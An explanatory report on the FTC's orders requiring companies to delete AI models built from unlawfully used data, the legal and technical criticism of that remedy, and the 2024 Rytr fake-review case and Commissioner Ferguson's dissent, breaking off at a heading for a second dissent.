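# FTC enforcement against AI under Benjamin Wiseman: the criticism and the later reversal

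## How the FTC came to order companies to delete AI models, 2019 to 2024

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law in the United States. Between 2019 and 2024 it ordered several companies to delete AI models and algorithms they had built with data they had wrongly obtained or used. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, or model deletion. Benjamin Wiseman, a staff official, led the FTC's privacy division for the later part of that period and explained the remedy in interviews. Scholars and industry groups objected to it. In December 2025 the agency, under new leadership, cancelled another AI order from that period, a 2024 settlement with Rytr, which makes a writing tool.

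### The agency and its main statute

Five commissioners head the FTC and serve staggered seven-year terms. Staff lawyers investigate companies and prosecute cases, but the commissioners vote on whether to bring a case or accept a settlement. The FTC (2025) describes the steps in a memo on its enforcement powers. The commissioners may issue a complaint once they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. The company can settle by signing a consent agreement, in which it admits no liability but gives up its right to go to court. The commission then takes public comments, usually for thirty days, before deciding whether to make the order final. A company that violates a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation. The FTC can also skip its internal process and ask a federal court for an injunction.

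Most of the deletion cases rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. The test for unfairness has three parts, and the FTC must satisfy all of them:

- the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
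- consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

In a deception case, the FTC usually compares what a company told people with what it did. It can bring an unfairness case against a company that made no promises, but that requires a judgement about harms and benefits.

Within the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, the Division of Privacy and Identity Protection handles these cases when they concern personal data. According to FTC web pages, it also enforces narrower laws such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which gives parents control over what online companies collect about their children. Wiseman headed the division as its associate director and oversaw more than 40 lawyers, according to a speaker biography from PLI, a legal training organisation. He had joined the FTC in 2022 from the office of the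 attorney general for the District of Columbia, where he ran consumer protection, and was a deputy director of the bureau before moving to the division. He had no vote on cases, and the FTC was using the deletion remedy before he joined.

### The first orders

The first deletion order came out of the Cambridge Analytica affair. The data analytics firm sold voter profiling to political campaigns. Commissioner Noah Phillips described how it got its data in *Opinion of the Commission*. The firm worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge researcher whose Facebook app offered people a few dollars to answer a survey and share their profile data. Half of the participants at first refused to share. Kogan and the firm then added a promise that the app would not download names or other identifiable information. But it collected each user's Facebook ID, which leads directly to that person's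 profile. The app took data from roughly 250,000 to 270,000 users and from 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends.

Kogan used the participants' survey answers and their "likes" of public Facebook pages to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. He could then score the participants' friends, who had never taken the survey. Cambridge Analytica wanted those scores, matched to voter records, more than the raw profiles, so an order that covered only the profiles would have let it keep the scores it had paid for.

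The FTC charged Cambridge Analytica with deception under Section 5. In November 2019, its *Final Order* required the firm to delete the Facebook data and any work product derived from it, including "any algorithms or equations" that originated even in part from the data. The firm had ten days from the order's effective date to delete the material, and then had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The FTC announced that the commissioners had voted 5-0. Their chairman, Joseph Simons, was appointed by President Trump. *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, by the law firm Mintz, calls this a settlement, but only Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled, and they too had to destroy algorithms. The company itself was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so no one had contested the remedy.

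Everalbum was an operating company in 2021. Its Ever app stored people's photos and videos, and in 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. The FTC (2021) alleged that Everalbum told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, but switched it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union and gave them no way to switch it off. The FTC also alleged that the company promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

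This was again a deception case under Section 5. The consent order required Everalbum to delete the retained photos and any "Affected Work Product", defined as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or ..." from the app's users (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2021). It had ninety days to comply. In January 2022 the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported to the FTC that it had deleted the models. Although this is the company's own account, Mintz reasonably treats it as evidence that these orders have led to the destruction of real algorithms.

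The third order, in March 2022, was against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. The FTC alleged that the companies had collected personal information from children under 13 without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, in violation of COPPA. The settlement required them to delete that information and any models or algorithms they had developed with it. Two more cases followed in the spring of 2023. One was against the education technology company Edmodo, over data from pupils as young as kindergarten age. The other was against Ring, Amazon's security camera business, which had to delete algorithms and other products derived from customers' videos that it had unlawfully reviewed. By July 2023 the FTC had used the remedy in five cases, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool?*,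 and had relied on children's privacy law in two of them.

### The case for deletion

Rebecca Slaughter, the FTC's acting chair in early 2021, compared the remedy to the FTC's routine practice of making sellers hand over the proceeds from deceptively marketed products. In remarks quoted in Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), she argued that a company that misuses personal data should likewise give up "not only the ill-gotten data, but also the benefits", which in Everalbum's case were the algorithms. For legal authority, she pointed to the commission's general power to order relief reasonably tailored to the violation.

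Commissioner Rohit Chopra criticized the FTC's earlier settlements for letting companies keep the "fruits" of their conduct and called the Everalbum order a "course correction", according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty*. One of those settlements, with Google and YouTube over the use of children's data for targeted advertising, did not require the companies to forfeit any intellectual property.

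Both arguments rest on the claim that a company profits from training a valuable model on data it had no right to use if the only penalty is a fine smaller than the model's value. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former FTC adviser on AI, told CyberScoop that fines mean little to the largest firms, whereas "the data and the models are where the money is". Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, expected the threat of deletion to also give companies a reason to keep good records, because a company that cannot show which data went into which model risks having to delete more than it otherwise would.

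The FTC also had limited power to collect money. It can seek penalties when a company breaches an existing order or certain rules and statutes, but ordinarily not for a first violation of Section 5. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, in a case related to Cambridge Analytica, because it had violated a 2012 order. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away what Wiseman described, in The Record's *A top FTC official on the consumer privacy message*, as the commission's most effective tool for returning money to consumers. Wiseman gave this as a reason for writing new rules and did not connect it to model deletion, but it helps explain why an order that took something other than money from a company would appeal to the agency.

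Wiseman's most quoted remark on model deletion comes from Tonya Riley's CyberScoop article of 5 July 2023, published when he was still acting associate director. He told Riley that deletion was a "significant part" of the FTC's enforcement strategy on AI, but that whether the agency sought it would depend on the facts of each case. Later accounts tend to omit that qualification. Wiseman also argued that Congress had written the FTC Act broadly so that the agency could deal with new technologies, though he said a comprehensive federal privacy law would make the job easier.

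In a mid-2024 interview with The Record, Wiseman said the FTC had required companies to delete products built from data in "about eight cases". He presented this as a way to address the incentive behind the conduct, which was to collect as much information as possible and make products out of it. By his count, about 17 other orders addressed the same incentive by requiring companies to collect less. He was sceptical of privacy rules that depend on notice and consent, since few people can read the policies they supposedly agree to, and he preferred orders that ban or limit a practice outright. Sherman, Wiseman and Patja's *Data Privacy and Consumer Protection with the FTC's Ben Wiseman* (2024), an April 2024 episode of the Lawfare podcast, also covered remedies beyond financial penalties.

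### Rite Aid

In December 2023 the FTC applied the remedy to a new kind of case. Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had misled people about their data, and Kurbo had bypassed parents. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had not told customers about its facial recognition system, but the FTC objected mainly to how badly the system worked and what employees did with the results, so it charged the company with unfairness. Mintz describes this as the first time the FTC used its unfairness authority against an allegedly discriminatory use of AI.

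Rite Aid ran the system in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020, with technology from two outside vendors. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) described how the system worked. Staff built a database of "persons of interest", people the company suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. Rite Aid told security employees to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and they enrolled at least tens of thousands of people, often from blurry camera stills or phone photos. Cameras captured the face of everyone who came in, and software compared each face with the database. If the similarity score passed a threshold, employees got a phone alert with the two pictures and an instruction, but generally not the score. For most entries, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

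The system produced thousands of false matches, by the FTC's account. Much of the evidence is geographical. Between December 2019 and July 2020:

- more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the store that had enrolled the person;
- more than 2,000 alerts came so soon after a match to the same entry in a distant place that one person could not plausibly have caused both;
- a single entry set off over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles.

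In May 2020, employees in the Bronx enrolled an image that generated over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5 percent of the national total for those weeks. More than 99 percent of the image's alerts came from in or near Los Angeles. The FTC gave no overall error rate, and probably nobody could have calculated one, because employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts.

The complaint attributes these errors to the company's decisions. Rite Aid did not ask either vendor for accuracy tests, even though the first vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. It did not measure false matches during its pilot, and it ignored its own standards for image quality. Its policy called for one or two hours of training, but it rarely checked that employees had received it, and the training materials barely mentioned false matches. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the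 programme listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Low-confidence matches, which are more often wrong, were significantly more common in stores in mainly Black or Asian areas than in mainly white ones. In one incident, employees called the police on a Black woman and asked her to leave after the system matched her to a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

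These episodes were the FTC's evidence for the first part of the unfairness test, substantial injury: false accusations in front of family or co-workers, searches, and customers turned away from a pharmacy without their medicines. The secrecy helps establish the second part, since shoppers can hardly avoid a system they do not know about. On the third part, the FTC asserted in one sentence that the benefits did not outweigh the harms, and it did not estimate how much theft the system had prevented. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested these arguments. The company disputed the allegations and said the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended before the FTC's investigation began, according to The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*.

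The proposed order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance or security for five years. According to the FTC's announcement, it also required the company to delete the images it had collected through the system and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. The last requirement mattered because Rite Aid had bought its technology, so any model trained on its customers' faces might well have belonged to a vendor. The vendors were not defendants, and the order affected them only through Rite Aid's duty to instruct them.

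Under other terms, Rite Aid would have to test any future automated biometric security system for accuracy before deploying it, notify people whom it enrolled or acted against, answer their complaints in writing, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. A second set of terms dealt with Rite Aid's violation of a 2010 FTC order on data security. The commissioners approved the case 3-0, with two seats vacant. Wiseman is not among the five principal attorneys named in the announcement.

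The deletion clause in the Rite Aid order is much like Everalbum's, but the FTC's allegations were more about how Rite Aid used the images it had to delete than how it collected them. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes a "significant expansion in scope" as the remedy grew more popular after 2019, and Rite Aid fits that description.

Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wanted other companies to study the whole order, which he called "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like" in a statement on the case. Two months later, in State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya* (2024), he tied that baseline to the unfairness test. He said that any company whose automated decisions might substantially injure people, in ways they could not avoid and without matching benefits, should expect the FTC to consider applying the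 same terms. He hoped the agency would not need them again but suspected that it might.

The order legally bound only Rite Aid. The FTC can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly repeat a condemned practice, but an FTC memo limits this to practices the commission has ruled unlawful in a litigated administrative case, and Rite Aid had settled in federal court. Bedoya's baseline was therefore a warning about future cases, and its force depended on whether commissioners would vote to bring them.

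## Objections to ordering the deletion of AI models

Critics have argued that a deletion order can cost a company far more than it gained from the data, that removing data from a model is technically difficult, and that the FTC may lack the power to order deletion. Because no company contested a deletion order, most of these arguments appear in law reviews and policy journals rather than in court filings.

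### Proportionality

The most detailed criticism is *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), by Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University. The paper starts with the wording of the orders, which cover any model developed "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company must delete a whole model if its training data included a single unlawful item, however little that item contributed. The rule applies whether or not the company knew about the item, and regardless of the model's value.

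Ordinary disgorgement is narrower than model deletion. A court makes a wrongdoer give up the profit attributable to the wrong, and the claimant must offer evidence for at least a reasonable approximation of that profit. The aim is to remove the profit while avoiding a penalty as far as possible. FTC officials borrowed the name, but their orders don't determine how much of a model's value came from the wrong. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Shakespeare, whose complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would supply about 0.000009 percent. If using the plays were unlawful, the rule would still require deleting the entire model, although it would probably write code and translate just as well without them.

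Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion was plausibly proportionate in the FTC's cases, because Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum built specialised tools whose value seems to have come mostly from the unlawful data. He is more worried about large general models and about private plaintiffs, who have less reason than a public agency to hold back. The New York Times has asked a court to order OpenAI's models destroyed under the Copyright Act, and Texas sought deletion in a biometric privacy case against Meta. Someone with a small claim could threaten a company's main asset and extract a settlement unrelated to any harm. In an early version of his article, *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), Wilf-Townsend wrote that deletion in the Times case would probably be disproportionate and contrary to law. In the 2025 version he is more cautious, and allows that deletion might be justified if OpenAI infringed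 copyright in huge portions of its training data.

He proposes that courts and agencies work through four questions:

1. Roughly what is the model worth, and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data? If most of it does, deletion is probably appropriate and the inquiry can usually stop.
2. If not, how blameworthy is the company? Repeated, knowing violations can justify an otherwise excessive order, while good faith and reliance on a supplier's assurances count against one.
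3. Who would suffer more? A judge should compare the harm the model would go on causing with the cost of destroying it, including the effect on outsiders such as businesses that depend on it.
4. Would a narrower order do? The company might retrain part of the model, filter its outputs, or pay a fee each time it reproduces protected material.

The third question has a precedent in property law. When someone unknowingly builds slightly over a neighbour's boundary, courts often let the building stand and award the neighbour money if the intrusion is small and removal would be very expensive. Courts still tend to favour the neighbour, and Wilf-Townsend thinks they should similarly tend to rule against a company that has broken the law.

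An invented example shows how Wilf-Townsend's test differs from the FTC's standard clause. Company A trains a small classifier entirely on unlawful data, and the classifier is worth $100,000. Company B has a model worth $100 million, and 0.1 percent of its training data is unlawful. If a model's value were proportional to the amount of data it was trained on, B would also have gained $100,000 from the violation (0.001 × $100 million). The standard clause would make both companies delete their models, so A would lose what it gained and B would lose a thousand times what it gained. Under Wilf-Townsend's test, A would lose its classifier at the first question, while B would go on to the remaining questions.

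The amount of data is a poor guide to its value, though. Suppose B's 0.1 percent is hospital records, and hospitals buy the model because of them. The records might then account for $30 million of the model's value. If B bought them from a broker who vouched for them, and a filter reliably stops the model from revealing them, deletion is hard to defend. But the case for deletion is strong if B knew it had no right to the records and users can extract patients' details, even though 99.9 percent of the data was lawful.

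Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell, is sceptical of the first question. Deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to put a price on data or on a loss of privacy, and the test brings those valuation problems back. Wilf-Townsend replies that rough estimates will often be enough, because the answer is fairly obvious for a huge general model or a narrow specialised one. That seems right for the extremes, but he concedes that a general model adapted with a small specialised dataset is harder, and many companies build products this way.

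Proponents of deletion defend its severity. Hutson and Winters (2022), in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, a conference draft by two privacy lawyers, accept that there is some truth in calling deletion a blunt hammer. But they think such a remedy is needed to remove the incentive to gather as much data as possible, and that it helps enforcers deal with companies that know far more about their own systems than enforcers do. They also write that an outdated privacy policy could be enough to contaminate a model. That risk would make companies careful, but an outdated policy is also the kind of minor fault for which Wilf-Townsend thinks destruction would be excessive.

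Jeremy Straub, a computer scientist at North Dakota State University, objects to destroying a model even when the company deserves to lose it. In *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society* (2023), he points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission does not burn the profits it takes from insider traders. He would usually make the company remove personal data and then release its algorithm to the public, or to nonprofits and government agencies. Where that was impossible, approved researchers might get restricted access. Straub thinks this could deter companies more than deletion does, because employees who remember how they built a model can build another, but a company cannot regain its lead once competitors have the same model.

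The proposal suits a model that does no harm in use and reveals nothing about the people in its training data. The second condition can be hard to verify. Wilf-Townsend cites work in which Google researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 training passages word for word, so withholding the dataset may not protect the people in it. Releasing Cambridge Analytica's algorithm would have given every political campaign a way to score voters' personalities. Straub does accept deletion for algorithms that don't benefit the public, perhaps with the government keeping an archive copy.

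### Removing data from a trained model

Many of the narrower orders that critics prefer assume that a company can remove the unlawful data from a model and keep the rest. This is difficult because of how training works. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, and a large language model can have hundreds of billions of them. Training software runs examples through the network, measures the errors, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Each adjustment can change many weights and builds on the previous ones. As a result, no particular weights belong to one photograph or document, and engineers cannot erase its influence as they would delete a row in a database. Deleting the original file does not change the weights.

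The surest way to remove the influence of unlawful data is to train a new model from scratch without it. For Company A's classifier, this might be cheap if lawful data were available. For large models, Wilf-Townsend cites training cost estimates of about $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The company also has to know which items to leave out, but developers often get their datasets from others, whose records of the contents may be incomplete or wrong.

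A company can reduce the work of retraining by planning ahead. *Machine Unlearning*, by Bourtoule and colleagues, proposed splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each, and combining the models' answers. To remove an item, the company retrains only the model that used it. With twenty equal parts and all the unlawful data in one of them, that would take roughly a twentieth of the work. If the unlawful items are scattered across all twenty, this advantage largely disappears. Each model also learns from less data, which can make the combined system less accurate. The company has to choose this design before training, so it doesn't help a company that has already trained an ordinary model and is ordered to delete it.

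In approximate machine unlearning, engineers adjust a finished model's weights, trying to make it behave as if it had never seen certain data. This takes much less computation than full retraining, but it does not guarantee that the data's influence is gone. Shi and colleagues tested such methods on language models in *MUSE* (2024) and found that the algorithms "generally fail to meet data owner expectations in preventing privacy leakage" and could make the models worse at other tasks.

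Researchers had already connected these techniques with the FTC's remedy. *AI Model Disgorgement: Methods and Choices* (2023), by Achille, Kearns and colleagues, considered ways to remove the influence of improper data without discarding the whole model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), by Cooper and colleagues, was more sceptical. It distinguished between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, and warned policymakers against assuming that one achieves the other.

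Output filters suppress private or copyrighted material without removing it from the model. They can block the most common ways of getting at that material, but a determined user may find another. A judge who accepted a filter or approximate unlearning in place of deletion would therefore have to tolerate imperfect compliance. Unlearning also fits poorly with the wording of the FTC's orders, because the company has still developed its model "in part" from the data in question.

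These problems weaken the alternatives to deletion more than deletion itself. Wilf-Townsend concedes that a court may sometimes prefer to order deletion because it is easier to administer. But deletion has practical problems too, and the FTC seems to have anticipated some of them. Its 2023 order against Ring excused the company from deleting a model or other work product if this was "technically infeasible".

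One problem is finding everything that a company derived from the data. Straub doubts that anyone could trace every direct and indirect use, especially without good records, and asks how the FTC would know that a company had finished deleting. The agency has relied on sworn statements. Developers also sometimes use one model to produce training data for another, which can pass on what the first model learned. Publicly released weights are even harder to remove. For example, Wilf-Townsend points out that an order against Meta would not bind the many people who already have copies of its Llama models. The threat of deletion may encourage better record-keeping, as Winters hoped, but that will not recover models already in circulation.

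### The FTC's authority

In 2021, the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to recover money for consumers in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. For years, lower courts had let the agency obtain refunds and the disgorgement of profits under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it seek injunctions in federal court. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the section authorises injunctions but not retrospective payments.

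*Proportionality and Due Process* (Stivers, 2021), a paper for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, describes the monetary remedies the FTC still had besides civil penalties. The agency could seek refunds or damages from companies that broke specific rules. For other violations of Section 5, it could ask a court for money only after an administrative case, and only if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

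Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion should survive the decision because the company pays no money and the order prevents future use of the model, which makes it a forward-looking injunction of the kind the court left in place. Kaminski finds it fascinating that "algorithmic disgorgement" may be lawful because it is misnamed. If deletion really recovered past profits, it would look more like the remedy the court ruled out.

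Slaughter and Chopra had defended deletion as a way to take back the benefits of misconduct, so a company contesting an order could quote them to argue that the FTC was getting around AMG, or punishing a first violation that carries no fine. The FTC would have a better defence if it showed that the model would go on causing harm. That should be possible for a model that exposes private information, but harder for one that uses skills learned from unlawful data for something harmless. Even with such proof, the company could still raise Wilf-Townsend's objection about proportion, because courts generally require an injunction to be no broader than necessary to cure the harm.

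No company had forced the FTC to defend its authority in court. As of 2025, Wilf-Townsend had found no judicial ruling on the remedy and no statute, regulation or agency guideline that defined when it was appropriate. Judges entered the Rite Aid and Ring orders, but both sides had agreed to the terms. The lack of rulings is weak evidence of whether the remedy is lawful, because it mainly reflects companies' preference for settling over fighting.

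Kaminski suspects that the commissioners were building a replacement for the financial remedies they had lost in AMG. That may explain why the FTC used deletion more often after the decision, but not why the FTC started using it, because the Cambridge Analytica order and the proposed Everalbum settlement both came earlier.

Hutson and Winters want Congress and state legislatures to write the remedy into law so that companies cannot challenge it for lack of authority. They would combine it with broader privacy rules, including requirements to limit data collection and record where data came from. The records would make deletion orders easier to carry out. A statute could give the FTC the authority to order deletion, but it would need further criteria for when to use that authority. The Copyright Act, for example, says courts "may" order the destruction of articles used to make infringing copies,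 and judges still weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest before ordering it.

Business groups have questioned the FTC's authority more broadly. In 2022, the agency asked for comments on possible rules for commercial surveillance, including a remedy to stop companies profiting from unlawful practices related to automated systems. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, welcomed the proposal and praised the FTC's use of algorithmic disgorgement to discourage deceptive data collection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) called for the agency to halt the process, citing AMG as evidence that the FTC cannot claim broad powers without an express grant from Congress. The Chamber made this argument against new rules, though opponents of model deletion could also use it. Stivers wanted Congress to tie any new financial remedies to actual consumer harm, a principle close to Wilf-Townsend's,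 but did not apply it to model deletion.

Law firms discussed model deletion directly, as a risk for clients to manage. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, described a company that trains a hiring model on its employees' résumés without their knowledge or consent, and suggested ways to avoid a deletion order. Hodge (2025) reported similar warnings in a risk management magazine article, *Understanding Algorithmic Disgorgement Risks of AI-Based Tools*. This advice shows that lawyers took the threat seriously, but it is not evidence that their clients or industry associations had taken a position against the remedy.

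### Harm that comes from using a model

Christina Lee, a legal scholar at George Washington University, raises a different objection, that "algorithmic disgorgement" now refers to two remedies. Data-based disgorgement destroys a model because its developer obtained the training data unlawfully, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Use-based disgorgement destroys a model because its use harms people, even if its developer obtained all the data lawfully. Wilf-Townsend's question about how much value came from unlawful data is little help in a use-based case, because there may be none.

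Lee compares use-based disgorgement to a product recall. As Kaminski explains in Jotwell, regulators can justify a recall by showing a pattern of hazardous defects, without proving that the manufacturer did anything wrong. They can also try milder measures, such as warning labels and minor repairs, before they make a seller stop production and offer refunds, whereas a deletion order imposes the most drastic remedy first.

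The Rite Aid order does not fit either category well, because it responded to a harmful use but its deletion clause covered models derived from customers' images. Lee points out that those models may not include the one that made the false matches. If a vendor had trained its matching software entirely on other people's faces, the clause would not have covered it. The five-year ban did more to protect Rite Aid's customers.

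Lee's other concern is that several companies may share responsibility for one AI system. One develops a general model, another adapts it, and a third sells a product based on it to a fourth. If a regulator orders the general model deleted because of what the fourth company did, it also harms every other business that relies on the model. The company at fault may lose little, especially if it can switch to another supplier. Lee therefore considers deletion inappropriate in many cases, though possibly justified when the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great.

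Lee wants regulators to match the remedy to the harm, consider the effects on everyone who depends on the model, and develop more alternatives to deletion. In the August 2026 podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee discussed several, including injunctions, fine-tuning, machine unlearning, and methods for estimating which training data influenced an output. Some of these face the technical limits already described. But regulators can impose testing, notice and complaint procedures like those in the Rite Aid order without machine unlearning. Those procedures respond more directly to the harm the FTC alleged than the order's deletion clause does.

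## The Rytr order, from settlement to cancellation

In September 2024, nine months after the Rite Aid settlement, the FTC accused the software company Rytr of selling an AI tool that was useful for little except writing fake reviews. Like the Rite Aid case, this one was about harm from using AI, but any deception would have come from Rytr's customers. The commissioners disagreed about whether Rytr was liable for that and whether the FTC should ban the tool.

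The case was one of five that the agency announced together as Operation AI Comply. In the other four, it accused companies of making false claims about their products. Three had promised buyers large incomes from online shops, and DoNotPay had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it could match a human lawyer. According to the FTC, all five commissioners backed those four cases but split 3-2 over Rytr. The two Republicans voted no, as the law firm Kelley Drye noted in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*.

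### The review tool and the charges

Rytr sold a "writing assistant" with 43 tools for particular kinds of text, such as emails, blogs and story plots. In April 2021 it began offering one called "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the user picked a language, a tone and a level of creativity, typed a few keywords or a title, and got up to three drafts to copy. A $29 monthly subscription gave unlimited use of all 43 tools.

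The FTC's main objection was that the tool made up details. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and got a review by a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Another entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", and got a review by a roofer who had used the company for over two years. Anyone who posted such a draft unchanged would almost certainly be posting a false review.

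Some subscribers produced far more reviews than any real customer could:

- 630 subscribers generated more than 100 reviews each, 114 more than 1,000, and 24 more than 10,000;
- one generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services;
- another generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or nearly one a minute around the clock;
- a third generated hundreds of reviews for garage door repair companies in thirteen cities.

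The FTC charged Rytr with deception and unfairness. Rytr had not lied to consumers itself, so the deception charge relied on a theory called means and instrumentalities, under which a firm breaks Section 5 by supplying others with the means to deceive consumers. On unfairness, the FTC argued that fake reviews take sales from honest businesses and lead shoppers to waste money, and that shoppers cannot avoid the harm because the reviews look real. It counted no offsetting benefits because it said the tool had "no or de minimis" legitimate use.

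When announcing the five cases, FTC chair Lina Khan said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Her statement explains why the FTC would pursue AI companies at all, but not why Rytr was responsible for what its customers might post. The majority published no separate opinion on the case, so its argument has to be judged by the complaint.

The claim about legitimate use is the weakest part of that argument. The figures describe the heaviest users, and the FTC did not say how many people had used the tool for one or two reviews of things they had bought. Rytr earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023. If all of that came from subscriptions at the highest monthly price, it would pay for nearly 11,000 of them for the full year. The 630 were therefore probably a small minority of subscribers, although many of the others may never have opened the review tool. The FTC could have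 argued only that the tool's benefits were small compared with the likely harm, which would have been enough for the unfairness charge.

The agency also did not identify any review written with Rytr that anyone had posted. It had the text of some drafts and could have searched for those sentences online, but the complaint mentions no such search.

### The settlement

Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*. The order banned it from selling or promoting any service "dedicated to" or marketed for generating consumer reviews or testimonials. The Federal Register's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) summarises the other terms, which covered record-keeping, compliance reports, monitoring and the order's 20-year duration. Rytr did not have to pay anything or delete any model or data. It had already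 withdrawn the review tool, and it could keep selling a general writing tool even if some customers used it to write reviews.

The notice lists the FTC's Division of Advertising Practices as the contact for the case. Wiseman headed a different division, Privacy and Identity Protection, so counting Rytr among his division's cases would require further evidence.

### Ferguson's dissent on deception

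*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traced the means and instrumentalities theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*. A clothing company had sold retailers garments falsely labeled as wool. It argued that it had deceived nobody because the retailers knew the labels were false. The Court held the company responsible anyway, because it had given retailers the means to defraud shoppers.

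Ferguson wrote that the FTC had traditionally used the theory in two situations. In one, a supplier sells something inherently deceptive or useful only for breaking the law, such as mislabelled art or the punch boards that shops once used for illegal lotteries. In the other, a supplier makes misleading statements that someone else repeats to consumers, as when the organisers of a pyramid scheme write sales material for recruits to pass on. Rytr had made no false statements, and people could use its tool to write honest reviews as well as false ones. If making such a tool was enough for liability, Ferguson argued, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be liable too.

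Ferguson drew support from a copyright case, *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984). Film studios had sued Sony, the maker of the Betamax video recorder, because people could use it to copy broadcasts unlawfully. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the machine was also capable of substantial lawful uses. Ferguson conceded that he might have supported the case against Rytr if its tool had no legitimate use, but he called the FTC's claim that it had none implausible. He reasoned that writing a good review takes time, and that a customer can start from an AI draft and correct whatever is wrong.

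Ferguson accepted that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses can be liable, but only if it knows or has reason to know that the buyer will use it to deceive people. He relied on *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), in which a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to another firm and did nothing even though it knew the firm was using the mark to pass off other clocks as the clockmaker's. He also cited *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court held that the makers of file-sharing software could be liable because they had distributed it to promote copyright infringement. The FTC had recently dropped a means and instrumentalities clause from a rule on impersonation after commenters objected that it would catch unwitting suppliers. It then proposed a version limited to suppliers who knew or had reason to know that their products would be used for impersonation.

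These precedents make a good case against the deception charge as the FTC wrote it, because the FTC did not allege that Rytr knew what its customers were doing. But Ferguson was inconsistent about how much knowledge the law requires. He began with "knows, or has reason to know" and ended by saying the government must show the defendant "knew". The difference matters because Rytr's records showed one account producing tens of thousands of reviews for replica handbags. A court might well have found that this gave Rytr reason to know, if the FTC had alleged that it did and shown that someone at the company had looked at the records or should have.

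The comparison with pencils is also weak because a pencil does not fill in the customer's experience, as Rytr's testimonial tool did. Rytr's whole package resembles a word processor, but the FTC had singled out that one tool.

Ferguson gave two further reasons why the case was against the public interest. He thought it was premature to regulate a technology whose potential nobody understood, and that holding a company liable for a product that helps people write threatened free speech. By the same logic, he argued, the FTC could ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review with it. The order left general writing tools alone, but Ferguson was objecting to the theory in the complaint, which had no such clear limit. His point about timing is less persuasive, because whether AI will one day match the human mind has little bearing on whether a fake review harms a shopper.

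Ferguson supported another AI case, the one against DoNotPay, because the company had deceived customers about what its service could do, which is ordinary deception under Section 5. In his separate statement, he added that he was not endorsing the California bar's claim that DoNotPay had practised law without a licence. He doubted that it would serve the public to enforce lawyers' monopoly aggressively against a company that offered accurate legal help or was honest about offering something less.

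### Holyoak's dissent on unfairness

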